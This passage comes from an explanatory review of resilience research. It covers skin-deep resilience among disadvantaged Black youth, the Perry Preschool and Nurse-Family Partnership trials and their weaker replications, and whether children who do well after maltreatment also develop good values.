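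The teenagers and their caregivers rated the teenagers' self-control from ages 17 to 19, and the team took blood at age 22. Good self-control predicted less depression, anxiety, aggression and substance use at 20, whatever the family's circumstances. Among more disadvantaged participants, however, the immune cells of those with high self-control appeared 1.5 years older on one clock and 2.3 years older on another than those of participants with low self-control. Among less disadvantaged participants, the cells of those with high self-control appeared 2.1 years younger on the first clock and 0.3 years younger on the second. At a typical level of disadvantage, self-control was unrelated to the cells' apparent age. The estimates are imprecise because only about 40 people were both more disadvantaged and low in self-control.

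### Why striving might harm the body

Brody and colleagues based their prediction on Sherman James's work on John Henryism, a style of coping marked by a determination to succeed through hard work even against overwhelming obstacles. James named it after John Henry, a Black railroad worker in American legend who beat a steam drill in a contest and then died of exhaustion. Poor adults who cope in this way have higher blood pressure than other poor adults.

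A teenager from a poor district who wants to go to college may have to study at a badly funded school, help look after her family and deal with people who expect little of her. This takes self-control, and exerting self-control releases stress hormones. A better-off student can relax afterwards, but the poorer student seldom can, so her hormone levels may stay high. Miller and colleagues suggest that this could eventually alter DNA methylation in her immune cells.

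Discrimination would add to the strain by blocking progress that effort should have brought. Success may also be isolating, because a student who reaches university can feel out of place there while losing touch with people at home. *Skin-deep resilience*, a digest from Brody's own Center for Family Research, adds that the conflicting demands of university and home may lead people to eat for comfort, sleep badly and stop exercising.

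There is little direct evidence for any of these mechanisms. Miller and colleagues tested whether obesity or general life stress explained the faster ageing, and found no support for either. They did not measure stress hormones in this group. Researchers are now looking at daily life for clues. For example, *Skin-deep resilience in Black youth* (Lam, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines striving and the effect of daily stress on sleep.

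*Framing resilience linked to parental ethnic-racial socialization as hidden* describes a rival theory that puts more weight on neighbourhoods. Segregation has left many Black Americans living near fast food and liquor stores, which offer short-term comfort but damage health later. This could explain why good mental health and poor physical health occur together, even if striving itself does no harm. The theory has more trouble explaining the difference between equally disadvantaged teenagers in Georgia, because those with more self-control used less alcohol and tobacco, though they may still have eaten more for comfort.

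### National samples

*College completion predicts lower depression but higher metabolic syndrome among disadvantaged minorities* (Gaydosh, Schorpp and colleagues, 2018) used data from Add Health, a national survey. Among young adults from disadvantaged backgrounds, Black and Hispanic college graduates were less depressed than non-graduates but more likely to have metabolic syndrome. Metabolic syndrome is a cluster of conditions, including high blood pressure, obesity and raised blood sugar, that makes diabetes and heart disease more likely. WUNC, a public radio station, reports a difference of roughly 9 percentage points among Black people. White graduates had less metabolic syndrome than white non-graduates.

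Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) review this and other tests in *Reflections on resilience*. In one, Miller and others compared people by their social position in childhood and adulthood. Those who had risen out of poverty had about as little depression as people who had always been well off, but their risk of metabolic syndrome was similar to that of people who had stayed poor.

This differs from the college result. If people who rise out of poverty have the same metabolic risk as those who stay poor, they have missed the usual physical benefits of success, but success has not harmed their bodies. Early poverty could have done lasting damage that later income can't repair. A comparison suggests that success itself harms health only if strivers are less healthy than similar people who strive less, as they were in Georgia and among Black and Hispanic graduates.

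Chen and colleagues also describe a study in which researchers gave volunteers a cold virus. Among people of colour who had grown up poor, the more conscientious were less depressed but more likely to develop an infection. Everyone received the virus, so differences in exposure can't explain the result. However, conscientiousness wasn't randomly assigned, so the result could reflect other differences between the volunteers.

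### Where the pattern weakens or disappears

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does High Self-Control Accelerate Epigenetic Aging in Low-Income Adolescents?*, looked for the pattern in saliva from 772 adolescents across the United States, aged 15 or 16 on average. They compared the 22% who gave themselves the highest possible score for perseverance with everyone else. Among low-income adolescents of colour, those with the top score appeared half a year older than the rest (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.9 years), but on only one of three epigenetic clocks. If the clocks were independent and perseverance had no effect, at least one would still give a significant result about 14% of the time. Miller and colleagues had found their largest difference on one of the two clocks that showed no overall difference in this study.

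There was no significant difference among white adolescents, but only 11 of them were in the high-perseverance group. Among better-off adolescents of colour, perseverance was linked to slower ageing, as it had been in Georgia. Neighbours also seemed to matter, based on adolescents' ratings of how far people nearby trusted each other and would step in if children misbehaved. On the clock that showed an effect, the results imply that perseverant adolescents of colour appeared about 1.5 years older than the others where they rated neighbours 2 out of 4, but only 0.4 years older where the rating was 3. Feeling connected to school made no such difference.

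A preregistered study of 208 Mexican-origin adults in California, *Associations between adolescent adversity and young adult depression symptoms and allostatic load* (Frazier, Guyer and colleagues, 2026), gave mixed results. People who had faced economic hardship but had few depressive symptoms at 26 tended to have a higher allostatic load, as the theory predicts. The interaction was only just significant, and would not be after correction for testing two kinds of adversity. A second measure of resilience showed no relation with allostatic load. The study used low depression as the sign of resilience, so it did not test whether striving does harm.

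Age may matter too. Thomas Tobin and Thorpe (2019), in *Do Psychosocial Resources Confer Physiological Risk?*, grouped 283 Black men in Nashville by resources such as coping strategies, a sense of control and social support. Among older men, but not younger ones, those with the most resources were the most likely to have a high allostatic load. This is hard to reconcile with the Georgia results at age 19, unless the harm to health takes longer to appear in cities or in men.

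In the general population, people with more self-control usually have better physical health. *Childhood self-control forecasts the pace of midlife aging* (2021) reports that children with good self-control in New Zealand's Dunedin study aged more slowly up to age 45. In *Self-control is associated with health-relevant disparities in buccal DNA-methylation measures*, older adults with less self-control appeared biologically older on some measures, but there was no such relation in children and adolescents. Skin-deep resilience is therefore at most an exception in particular groups.

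### Psychological costs

Successful people from poor families can have skin-deep resilience and still be in good mental health. In the 2013 Georgia study, the most disadvantaged children whom teachers rated best went on to report the fewest depressive symptoms and behaviour problems of all. Participants might have hidden their distress, especially if they prided themselves on coping, but Miller and colleagues also used caregivers' reports of anxiety and aggression and found the same benefit.

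Researchers could still have missed some psychological costs. Depression questionnaires are a poor measure of loneliness or difficulty trusting a partner, and a student who feels out of place at university may not be depressed. Werner had noticed a certain aloofness in the resilient adults she studied.

*Correlates of low resilience and physical and mental well-being among Black youths* notes that young people who do well at school can still experience worry or depression. These students differ from the strivers in Georgia, whose mood was good.

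### Doubts about cause and measurement

All of these comparisons are observational. Suppose an eldest daughter looks after three younger children every evening. Her teachers may rate her as unusually responsible, and she may also be short of sleep. Her duties at home could raise her blood pressure even if self-control did her no harm. Counting the family's risk factors does not solve this problem, because two families with the same count can place very different burdens on a child.

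Comparing twins reduces this problem. The Center for Family Research cites a 2020 twin study by Chen and others that found evidence of skin-deep resilience in low-grade inflammation. But parents may also rely more on the more responsible twin.

The physical measures are also open to dispute. Brody and colleagues' allostatic load score included three stress hormones, while Frazier and colleagues' included none and relied more on cholesterol, blood sugar and inflammation. Two studies can therefore report results for "allostatic load" while measuring mostly different things. Epigenetic clocks are even harder to interpret in young people. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a fast clock might reflect early maturity rather than premature wear, though they think this is unlikely.

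Researchers also have many ways to look for the pattern. In these studies, striving can mean self-control, perseverance, conscientiousness, John Henryism or finishing college. Disadvantage can mean family risk, a poor neighbourhood or discrimination. Health can mean allostatic load, epigenetic age, metabolic syndrome, diabetes, inflammation or catching a cold. That makes 90 combinations. Even if there were no real interactions, about two of the 90 would be significant in the predicted direction by chance. A similar problem misled researchers who studied candidate genes.

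The evidence for skin-deep resilience is stronger than the evidence for those genes, because the pattern has also appeared in large national surveys. However, Brody, Chen or Miller took part in much of the work, so more tests by independent teams would help. There is good evidence that success and good mental health do not bring disadvantaged Black Americans the physical health that usually goes with them. It is less clear that striving itself damages their health.

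### Family programmes

Trials can show whether better support reduces the physical harm of adversity. The review *The epigenetic impacts of social stress* reports that programmes to increase parents' support for disadvantaged children and adolescents reduced signs of inflammation in the blood. These results are useful because families could get this practical help while they were still poor.

The teenagers in Miller and colleagues' study took part in a trial of one such programme, Adults in the Making, for rural Black families with teenagers nearing the end of school. The programme had no overall effect on their epigenetic age. It did not change their mood or behaviour either, so it may have been too weak for the trial to test whether family support protects the body.

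Both results are averages for everyone offered a programme, so they reveal little about the teenagers who strive hardest. To show that support reduces the harm striving does to health, researchers would need a trial in which support helps disadvantaged teenagers with high self-control more than others.

Schools may be able to help too. A policy brief from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research reports that students of colour showed fewer signs of metabolic syndrome at schools whose mission statements acknowledged race. But students were not randomly assigned to these schools, and such a mission statement may simply be a sign of a better school.

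Kathleen Mullan Harris, who led the Add Health research on college, warned against taking it as advice to avoid college. She wants policies that make upward mobility less stressful for people from minorities. Her study covered only young adulthood, so she could not weigh the physical risks against the benefits of a degree over a lifetime.

### Resilient in which domain?

In the 2013 Georgia study, allostatic load had almost no correlation with depressive symptoms (−0.04), behaviour problems (0) or participants' own reports of poor health (0.04). Asking the young people how they felt would therefore have revealed almost nothing about their allostatic load. According to *Allostatic load profiles, resilience, and psychosocial adaptation in young adults*, large studies of adults usually find that people with a higher load are more depressed. Mood may therefore be a better guide to load later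 in life or in other groups.

Researchers can therefore call people resilient only in the domains they have measured. Requiring success in more domains lowers the number of people who qualify, as in Widom's cohort, but the Georgia results also suggest that a factor which helps in one domain may do harm in another. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should measure mental and physical health in the same people before they call anything protective. In the Bucharest trial, for example, the children who received foster care had higher IQs but also, by their early twenties, a higher body mass index.

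Some ways of coping may avoid the trade-off. Chen and Miller have studied one called "shift-and-persist", in which people change how they think about a problem they can't control while staying hopeful and finding meaning in their lives. Among young people from poor families, it has been linked to less inflammation and obesity, fewer asthma symptoms and less depression. Since it usually develops in adolescence, Chen and colleagues suggest teaching it earlier to children who face adversity, alongside efforts to reduce the adversity.

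## Perry Preschool and the Nurse-Family Partnership

Resilient children in the cohort studies mostly found support by luck, from a devoted grandmother or a teacher who took an interest. Two American programmes tried to provide it deliberately. In the 1960s, teachers at the Perry Preschool in Ypsilanti, Michigan, taught poor three- and four-year-olds and visited their mothers every week. Since the late 1970s, the Nurse-Family Partnership has sent nurses to first-time mothers from early pregnancy until the child's second birthday. Researchers tested both in randomized trials and later reported fewer arrests among the children who had received help. Larger trials of similar programmes have mostly been disappointing.

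### The Perry children

The psychologist David Weikart enrolled 123 Black children from poor families in the Perry Preschool study between 1962 and 1965. They had scored roughly 70 to 85 on an IQ test, compared with a national average of 100. He assigned 58 to the preschool and 65 to a control group. Most of the control children stayed at home, because few preschools for poor children existed before the federal Head Start programme began in 1965.

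Assignment to the Perry program was mostly random. Each year the staff ranked the new children by IQ, put alternate names into two groups, and swapped some children to balance the groups for sex and social background. They then tossed a coin to decide which group would attend. Afterwards they moved a few children whose mothers had jobs into the control group, because these mothers couldn't be at home for the teacher's visits. At the start of the study, 31% of the control mothers were working, compared with 9% of the mothers in the preschool group. The staff also put younger siblings in the same group as their older siblings instead of randomizing them separately.

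Children attended on weekday mornings, with about one teacher for every six children. Each child chose an activity, carried it out and then told the others about it, which gave him practice in planning, persisting and taking turns. In the afternoons the teacher visited families and worked with mother and child together. *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations*, which reviews several early trials, reports 12 hours of teaching a week plus a two-hour home visit. Most children attended for two school years of about 30 weeks each, which comes to about 840 hours including home visits. This is nearly four times as long as a typical Big Brothers Big Sisters mentor spends with a child.

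### IQ, school and crime

Weikart's foundation, HighScope, published the main results at ages 27 and 40, in reports by Lawrence Schweinhart and colleagues in 1993 and 2005.

| Outcome | Preschool group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average IQ at 5 | 95 | 84 |
| Average IQ at 10 | 85 | 85 |
| Finished high school or an equivalent by 27 | 71% | 54% |
| Earned at least $2,000 a month at 27 | 29% | 7% |
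| Arrested five or more times by 27 | 7% | 35% |
| Employed at 40 | 76% | 62% |
| Median yearly earnings at 40 | $20,800 | $15,300 |
| Arrested five or more times by 40 | 36% | 55% |

The preschool group's lead in IQ had vanished by age 10. Researchers call this fade-out, and it often happens because the control children catch up once they start school. In Ypsilanti, the control group's average hardly moved while the preschool group's fell by ten points. Because an IQ score compares a child with others of the same age, the fall meant that the preschool children had stopped learning faster than their neighbours, not that they had lost abilities. *Reducing Racial Inequities in Health* reports that they still had higher achievement scores than the control group at 10, despite equal IQs, and suggests that they were more motivated to learn.

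The difference in crime lasted, though it narrowed. By age 27, control participants were five times as likely as preschool participants to have been arrested at least five times, but by 40 they were only one and a half times as likely. If the arrest records are equally complete for both ages, many members of the preschool group reached their fifth arrest between 27 and 40, later than the control group.

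*The Perry Preschoolers at Late Midlife* (Heckman and Karapakula, 2019) followed the participants to about age 55. It found lasting effects on crime, employment, health, and cognitive and other skills, and these effects were especially strong for men. The effect on cognitive skills is surprising because the early IQ gains had faded, but work and schooling can also develop such skills.

### How a preschool might reduce crime

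James Heckman, an economist at the University of Chicago, has argued that most of Perry's benefits came from social and emotional skills. Teachers rated the children who had attended the preschool as less aggressive and disruptive between the ages of seven and nine. In 2013, Heckman, Rodrigo Pinto and Peter Savelyev estimated how much of each adult result such skills could explain. For crime, they multiplied the programme's effect on childhood behaviour by the relation between that behaviour and adult crime. Better behaviour accounted for a sizeable part of the reduction in crime, and stronger academic motivation helped to explain why women got further in school.

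Later research fits this account. *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* reports on a trial that added lessons in language and social skills to Head Start classrooms. Gains in vocabulary and early reading faded after the children started school, but social and emotional gains lasted to the end of elementary school. A child who listens and takes turns may get on better with each new teacher and so have more reason to behave well.

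Heckman's calculation is less secure than the trial itself, because the coin toss randomised who attended the preschool, not how the children behaved at eight. If the home visits made mothers calmer, and this made their children both better behaved at eight and more law-abiding as adults, Heckman would be attributing some of the mothers' effect to the children's skills. Heckman and Karapakula point to better home environments and stronger attachment to parents as important sources of the long-term benefits. This fits the studies of resilience, since it suggests that Perry worked partly by improving the care children received from their families.

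The preschool cost nearly $18,000 per child in 2006 dollars. Heckman and other colleagues estimated in 2010 that the programme returned 7 to 10% a year to society. The rate of return is the interest rate at which the money spent would have grown to equal the benefits. If all the benefit arrived at age 40, a dollar spent on a four-year-old would have to produce about $11 for a 7% return and about $31 for a 10% return. HighScope had earlier claimed a return of about $16 for each dollar.

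These estimates depend heavily on crime. HighScope attributed 88% of the public's gain to savings from reduced crime, including the suffering that potential victims were spared, which analysts have to express in money. In a group of 58 people, valuing one murder at several million dollars can change the result considerably. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to what a government would save by opening preschools where crime is lower or the justice system cheaper.

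### The small-sample objection

With groups of 58 and 65 people, a difference in percentages usually has to reach about 18 points to be statistically significant. The 19-point gap in repeated arrests at age 40 is just above that threshold, and the data are compatible with a true gap of about 2 to 36 points. If two more people in the preschool group had been arrested five times, the result would not have been significant.

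The researchers also measured many outcomes. In 2008 the economist Michael Anderson adjusted for the number of outcomes in Perry and two similar trials, and found lasting benefits for girls but none that he could establish for boys. Heckman's team has found benefits for both sexes and, at age 55, especially for men. Because these careful analyses disagree about which sex benefited, claims about either one deserve little confidence. The overall result is stronger because the effects on schooling, work and crime are all in the same direction.

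Heckman and Karapakula designed their tests to account for the flaws in the assignment. Because nobody knows exactly which children the staff moved, they considered the possible transfers and based their tests on those least favourable to finding an effect. Some effects remained significant, so the transfers of children with working mothers are unlikely to have produced the whole result. Their tests can't make the estimates precise, though, or show that a preschool elsewhere would do as well.

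Heckman and Karapakula also studied the participants' children, and found that the preschool group's children had fewer school suspensions, more education and work, and less involvement in crime than the control group's. The Heckman Equation's *Perry Preschool*, a page on a website that promotes Heckman's research, presents this as evidence that early education can break the cycle of poverty. However, the data on the children came from their parents' own reports. The programme may also have changed how many children participants had, when they had them and with whom, so the two sets of children could differ for reasons other than how their parents raised them. The result is plausible if Perry made its participants steadier parents, but it comes from the same small sample and has the same weaknesses.

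### Pre-kindergarten in Tennessee

*Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger trial with the opposite result. Tennessee offers a free year of pre-kindergarten to four-year-olds, mostly from low-income families. At sites with too many applicants, the researchers had schools offer places at random, then followed 2,990 children in state education records.

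*Effects of the Tennessee Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* reports that, among the 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to extra testing, those who attended pre-kindergarten were ahead on achievement tests at the end of the year. According to Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews trials of social programmes, the lead faded in elementary school. By third grade the control group was significantly ahead in mathematics and science. By sixth grade the pre-kindergarten group was behind academically, had more disciplinary offences and worse attendance, and was more likely to receive special education. The groups did not differ in how many children repeated a year.

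Dale Farran, one of the researchers, told The Hechinger Report that for poor children "something is not better than nothing". But a third of the control group went to Head Start, a private preschool or both, according to Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*. If those places were as good as the state's, this would shrink any measured benefit of the state programme. It couldn't explain why children in the state programme fell behind, unless the alternatives were much better.

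Tennessee's children also spent more time in class than Perry's, at five and a half hours a day, so a lack of hours is not the explanation either. But they attended for one year, in classes of about 20, going by Chalkbeat's figures of 18,500 children in 925 classrooms. Perry had far more teachers per child and added the weekly home visits. Farran has suggested that Tennessee's classrooms relied too much on whole-class teaching and strict control of behaviour. The trial did not vary these practices, so it can't test her explanation.

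Sixth grade may be too early to judge the Tennessee programme. A study of preschool lotteries in Boston, by Guthrie Gray-Lobe, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters, found no lasting effect on test scores but an increase of about eight percentage points in on-time college enrolment. But the Boston preschools also reduced disciplinary problems, and Perry's children were better behaved than their control group by the age of nine, whereas Tennessee's were worse behaved than theirs. If Heckman is right that preschool improves adult outcomes by improving behaviour, there is little reason to expect a late benefit in Tennessee.

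### What the nurses do

The Nurse-Family Partnership starts earlier than Perry Preschool and works through the mother. The psychologist David Olds developed it in Elmira, New York, for women expecting their first child. The full programme includes up to 64 nurse visits, about 14 in pregnancy and 50 afterwards.

J-PAL's *Randomized Evaluation of the Nurse Family Partnership in South Carolina* describes visits of 60 to 90 minutes, weekly for the first month and then every two weeks until the birth. During pregnancy, the nurse talks with the woman about smoking, diet, warning signs and medical care. After the birth, the nurse shows the mother how to read the baby's signals, respond to crying, play, and make the home safe. She also helps the mother plan her schooling, work and any further pregnancies, and refers her to other services. The nurse aims to build trust so that the mother will raise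 difficult subjects such as violence at home.

### Elmira, Memphis and Denver

Olds led the three American trials that established the Nurse-Family Partnership's reputation. The table shows results first for women whom nurses visited both before and after the birth, then for the control group.

| | Elmira, New York | Memphis, Tennessee | Denver, Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 1978–80 | 1990–91 | 1994–95 |
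| Women in the trial | 400, mostly white | 1,139, mostly Black; 743 followed after birth | 735, nearly half Mexican American |
| Average nurse visits before and after birth | 9 and 23 | 7 and 26 | 7 and 21 |
| Harm to children | 0.29 and 0.54 verified reports of maltreatment per mother by age 15 | 0.43 and 0.55 medical visits involving injury or poisoning by age 2 | No comparable result |
| Later pregnancies or births | 1.3 and 1.6 further births by age 15, poor unmarried mothers only | 36% and 47% pregnant again within two years | 29% and 41% pregnant again within two years |

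In the Elmira trial, nurse visits led to one fewer verified report of maltreatment for every four mothers. This is the best evidence that the programme can protect children from abuse and neglect, but the effect emerged slowly. Among poor, unmarried teenagers, child protective services had verified abuse or neglect by age two in 4% of the families that nurses visited, compared with 19% in the control group, and even this difference was not quite statistically significant. John Eckenrode and colleagues reported in 2000 that the later reduction also depended on the level of violence in the home, with no clear effect on maltreatment where the mother had suffered frequent violence from a partner.

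At 15, the Elmira children of poor, unmarried mothers reported an average of 0.20 arrests if their families had received the full programme of nurse visits, compared with 0.45 in the control group. HomVEE, a US government review of home-visiting research, lists 27 outcomes at 19 for 231 young people. Those in the full programme differed significantly from the control group on four, all concerning lifetime arrests or convictions, so these are largely a single finding. The groups did not differ significantly in high school graduation, drug use or employment.

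The effect on arrests at 19 was mainly among girls. In the full programme, 10% of girls had been arrested, compared with 30% of control girls. That 10% is only four or five people, because the full programme group had about 91 young people, around half of them girls. Visits in pregnancy alone had no significant effect on crime.

In Memphis, Kitzman, Olds and colleagues (2019), in *Prenatal and Infancy Nurse Home Visiting and 18-Year Outcomes*, found no significant effect on behavioural health at 18. Young people whose mothers had few psychological resources, such as confidence and good mental health, did have better cognitive skills if nurses had visited. The Nurse-Family Partnership itself reports a net saving to government of $4,732 per family. Contemporary OB/GYN (2024) reports that visited mothers were 79% less likely to have severe (stage 2) high blood pressure.

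The Denver trial tested whether the visitor needed to be a nurse. *Follow-up study on the long-term effectiveness of the home-visiting program "ProKind"* reports 235 women with nurses, 245 with paraprofessionals (who had no professional training in health care), and 255 controls. The paraprofessionals' effects were typically about half as large as the nurses', and few were significant. Paraprofessionals made about 23 visits on average and nurses 28, so the number of visits explains little of the difference.

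### England, South Carolina and British Columbia

In the three most important later trials, in England, South Carolina and Canada, the Nurse-Family Partnership failed to improve the main outcomes that researchers had named in advance. Michael Robling and colleagues published the English results in 2016. *Study* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2025) summarizes the latest results from South Carolina. Catherine, MacMillan and colleagues reported the Canadian results in *Effectiveness of nurse-home visiting in improving child and maternal outcomes* (2023).

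| Trial and main outcome | Offered a nurse | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| **England, 1,645 women aged 19 or under** | | |
| Smoked in late pregnancy | 56% | 56% |
| Average birth weight | 3,217 g | 3,197 g |
| Child had an emergency visit or hospital admission by 2 | 81% | 77% |
| Pregnant again within two years | 66% | 66% |
| **South Carolina, 5,670 women on low incomes** | | |
| Premature or small baby, or death around birth | 26.9% | 26.1% |
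| Child's death, major injury, or concern about abuse or neglect by 2 | 27.3% | 26.8% |
| **British Columbia, 739 women under 25** | | |
| Child injuries needing health care, per 1,000 child-years | 316 | 305 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. South Carolina's third main outcome was the time between births, and earlier analyses found only limited effects on it. The overall result is persuasive because the trial was large enough to rule out a reduction of more than about 2.3 percentage points in the rate of injury, maltreatment or death. Children whose mothers had been offered a nurse were slightly less likely to visit an emergency department, at 2.9 percentage points below the control rate of 72.8%.

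The Canadian trial was smaller. Its results rule out a reduction in injuries of more than about 22%, but a smaller, still useful reduction is possible. The researchers also reported that injured children in the nurse group spent a total of 17 days in hospital, compared with 54 in the control group. But one control child accounted for 30 of the 54 days, and there were only 11 hospital stays in the whole trial.

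Mothers in British Columbia who had a nurse reported better language and less problem behaviour in their children at age two. The differences were modest, at about 0.16 and 0.24 standard deviations. Interviewers who did not know which group each child was in tested 377 of the children at home and found no difference in language or cognition. Perhaps the nurses had taught mothers to notice more of their children's words, or mothers wanted to show that the programme had worked. Nobody checked the mothers' reports of behaviour this way, because behaviour is harder for an outsider to judge in one visit.

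In *Effects of nurse-home visiting on intimate partner violence and maternal income* (Catherine, 2025), the Canadian mothers also reported less violence from partners and higher incomes. These results matter because a safer home could plausibly protect a child, but they too rely on what mothers said, and the researchers classed them as exploratory.

Results elsewhere are mixed. In a Dutch trial with 460 women, Jamila Mejdoubi and colleagues found that child protection services had received reports about 11% of the visited children by age three, compared with 19% of the controls. Of the later results, this comes closest to repeating the Elmira finding. In England, visited children read better at seven, but there was no reduction in maltreatment. In Germany, the similar ProKind programme had no effect on problem behaviour at two but appeared to reduce it at seven, based on mothers' reports.

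Child Welfare Monitor's *Home visiting more hype than hope* (2025), a critical commentary, says the wider evidence for home visiting shows scattered, modest benefits in "a sea of findings of no effect". It notes that federal spending on such programmes is due to rise from $500 million in 2023 to $800 million in 2027. The criticism of self-reports is fair. Small trials often miss modest effects, so counting the null findings is less informative, although South Carolina's trial was not small.

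### Why the early trials did better

Better services for control groups are one possible reason. Women in England and British Columbia had free health care and could turn to midwives or public health nurses, whereas services in Elmira in 1978 were more limited. Catherine and colleagues suggest this may have reduced the effect on injuries in Canada. But if ordinary services were already doing what the nurses do, the control groups should have been doing well. In England, 56% of the control group still smoked in late pregnancy and 66% were pregnant again within two years. The explanation is even weaker for South Carolina, where records showed a death, major injury or concern about maltreatment for more than a quarter of the control children.

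The early trials may also have reached families at higher risk. In Elmira, poor and unmarried women gained most, so recruiting better-off women would weaken the average effect. But hardship was also common among the women in British Columbia, where 56% had been maltreated in childhood and almost two in five had experienced violence from a partner in the past year. In South Carolina, researchers found no effect on birth outcomes even among women who were very young, had not finished school or had mental health problems.

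Testing many outcomes could explain more of the difference. Suppose a programme reduces the share of children who are later arrested from 30% to 25%, and researchers test it with 100 children in each group. The observed gap must reach about 12 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result will be at least double the true five-point benefit, even if the researchers do everything correctly. Researchers who test dozens of outcomes are likely to find a few such exaggerated results, and repeat trials of a programme that became famous for them will tend to find smaller benefits. The later trials named a few main outcomes in advance, which makes lucky findings less likely.

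Programmes may also get worse as they expand. Olds ran his trials himself, with carefully chosen staff, while South Carolina doubled its programme from 500–600 women a year to about 1,200. Women in British Columbia received 41 visits on average, compared with 32 in Elmira, so the number of visits is not an obvious cause there. Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme better illustrates the risk, since the state kept the idea of a preschool for poor children but not Perry's staffing or home visits.

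The trials also measured different things. A nurse may persuade a worried mother to take her baby to hospital, which adds to the count of medical visits even if the baby is safer. Nurses may also notice abuse that would otherwise go unreported. Both effects could hide a real benefit in England or South Carolina. Effects on crime cannot be measured in two-year-olds. The difference in arrests among the Elmira children appeared only in their teens, so the later trials have not yet tested the programme's best-known claim, that it reduces crime.

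Chance findings in the early trials probably explain much of the gap, and better services and weaker delivery probably contributed in some places. Because the Elmira benefits appeared late, there is reason to keep following the children in the newer trials, but not to assume that the same benefits will appear.

### What the trials show about causes

Despite its flaws, Perry is fairly good evidence that early support can change how poor children's lives turn out. Together with the Bucharest foster care trial, it strongly suggests that some children who do well after adversity would not have done so without help. However, neither Perry nor the nurse trials can show which parts of their programs worked. Perry's benefits could have come from the classroom, the home visits or both.

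The Tennessee preschool trial and the later nurse trials show that a programme's label is a poor predictor of its effect. The Cambridge-Somerville study had already shown that extra attention from professionals can leave children no better off.

Even where support seems to have worked, most of the differences between children remained. In British Columbia, problem behaviour varied about as much among children in the nurse-visited group (a standard deviation of 9.2 points) as among the controls (9.0). A randomly chosen child from the nurse-visited group would have fewer reported problems than a randomly chosen control about 57 times in 100. A child's group accounts for less than 2% of the variation in behaviour, and predicts it about as weakly as an ACE score predicts mental health.

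Perry had a much larger effect on crime, but its outcomes varied widely too. If the preschool prevented repeated arrests for some children and caused them for none, the control group's rate implies that about 26 of the 58 preschool children would have been arrested fewer than five times by age 40 without the programme, and that about 11 more stayed below five arrests because they attended. The other 21 were arrested at least five times despite attending. They may have needed support that continued after they started school, which Perry did not provide.

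## Whether children who do well also acquire good values

Most studies of resilience judge people by normative adjustment, meaning whether they meet a society's usual expectations, such as doing well at school and work, having stable relationships, and avoiding crime and mental disorder. Someone can meet all of these while bullying colleagues and cheating customers. Even the Kauai study recorded little about people's concern for anyone outside their families. Far fewer researchers have studied whether people develop good values despite a bad upbringing.

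### What the usual criteria leave out

Masten points out that a resilient government could commit atrocities against children, because in systems theory resilience means only that a system keeps working under threat. Developmental scientists use the word approvingly, but their approval depends on the criteria they choose. Several of the developmental tasks Masten lists concern other people, such as getting along with classmates, following the law and, from early adulthood, civic engagement. But a boy can get along with his classmates by joining in when they pick on someone.

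Obedience is a poor substitute for good values, because its worth depends on who makes the rules. In German-occupied Poland, where hiding a Jewish family was punishable by death, a neighbour who reported a woman for doing so did better at the task of following the law than she did.

The Canadian researcher Michael Ungar criticized the usual criteria for a different reason. He interviewed young people whom schools, courts and clinics regarded as failures. In *Nurturing Hidden Resilience in Troubled Youth* (2004), he argued that some of them coped through gangs, drugs or crime, which gave them friends, respect and a sense of control they couldn't find elsewhere. Masten similarly notes that young people who face discrimination may look for acceptance in groups with different standards.

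Ungar's interviews are useful evidence of what a gang offers a boy, and anyone who wants him to leave will have to offer something similar. But the people he robs would not say he is doing well. If resilience requires only coping, a resilient person can have any values.

Bruce Ellis, who helped develop the idea of orchid and dandelion children, and the psychologist Willem Frankenhuis have an evolutionary explanation for such behaviour. In *Beyond Risk and Protective Factors* (2017), they and their colleagues argued that harsh conditions shape children's strategies and skills as well as causing damage. A child who can't rely on adults' promises may be sensible to take a small reward now rather than wait for a larger one. Physically abused children can recognize an angry face from less information than other children, which helps if they need to get away. There is still little evidence for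 many of the proposed skills.

A strategy can suit a child's surroundings and still harm other people. Hitting first may keep a boy safe on a dangerous street. If he still does it after moving somewhere peaceful, improving his mood or reading may not stop him, because he would also have to learn that he can trust the people around him.

### Arrests after abuse or neglect

Some of the best figures on harm to others come from Cathy Spatz Widom's cohort of children with court records of abuse or neglect. *An Update on the "Cycle of Violence"* (Widom and Maxfield, 2001) reports a search of the arrest records of 908 of these people and 667 matched controls, when their average age was 32. The control figure for any arrest comes from a summary by the US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs.

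| Arrest record | Abused or neglected | Controls | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest, except for traffic offences | 49% | 38% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Arrest as a juvenile | 27% | 17% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Arrest as an adult | 42% | 33% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 18% | 14% | 4 | 1.3 |
| More than five arrests | 17% | 9% | 8 | 1.9 |

Most of the maltreated children had no arrest for violence, but 18% did, compared with about 14% of the controls. Even if maltreatment caused the whole difference, about 14 of every 18 maltreated people with such an arrest would probably have had one anyway.

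Widom and Maxfield had earlier emphasized that most of the maltreated children did not become offenders. They withdrew that conclusion once almost half of the group, including almost two thirds of the men, had been arrested for some offense. The figures had risen as the cohort aged. In the late 1980s, when the average age was about 26, only 11% of the maltreated group and 8% of the controls had been arrested for violence.

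Maltreated women were more likely than control women to have an arrest for violence. Maltreated men were no more likely than control men to have one, but they had more such arrests on average. Maltreatment was also associated with violent arrests among Black people but not among white people. Widom and Maxfield speculated that the reasons might include poverty, neighbourhood violence or treatment by the juvenile authorities. Arrest records reflect police decisions as well as behaviour, so some of these differences may be due to policing.

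Neglected children were almost as likely to be arrested for violence as those who had been physically abused. The neglected children can't all have been copying a violent parent, so a lack of care may itself make violence more likely. Maltreatment had little relation to whether young offenders stopped offending. Among people arrested as juveniles, 71% of the maltreated group and 66% of the controls were arrested again as adults.

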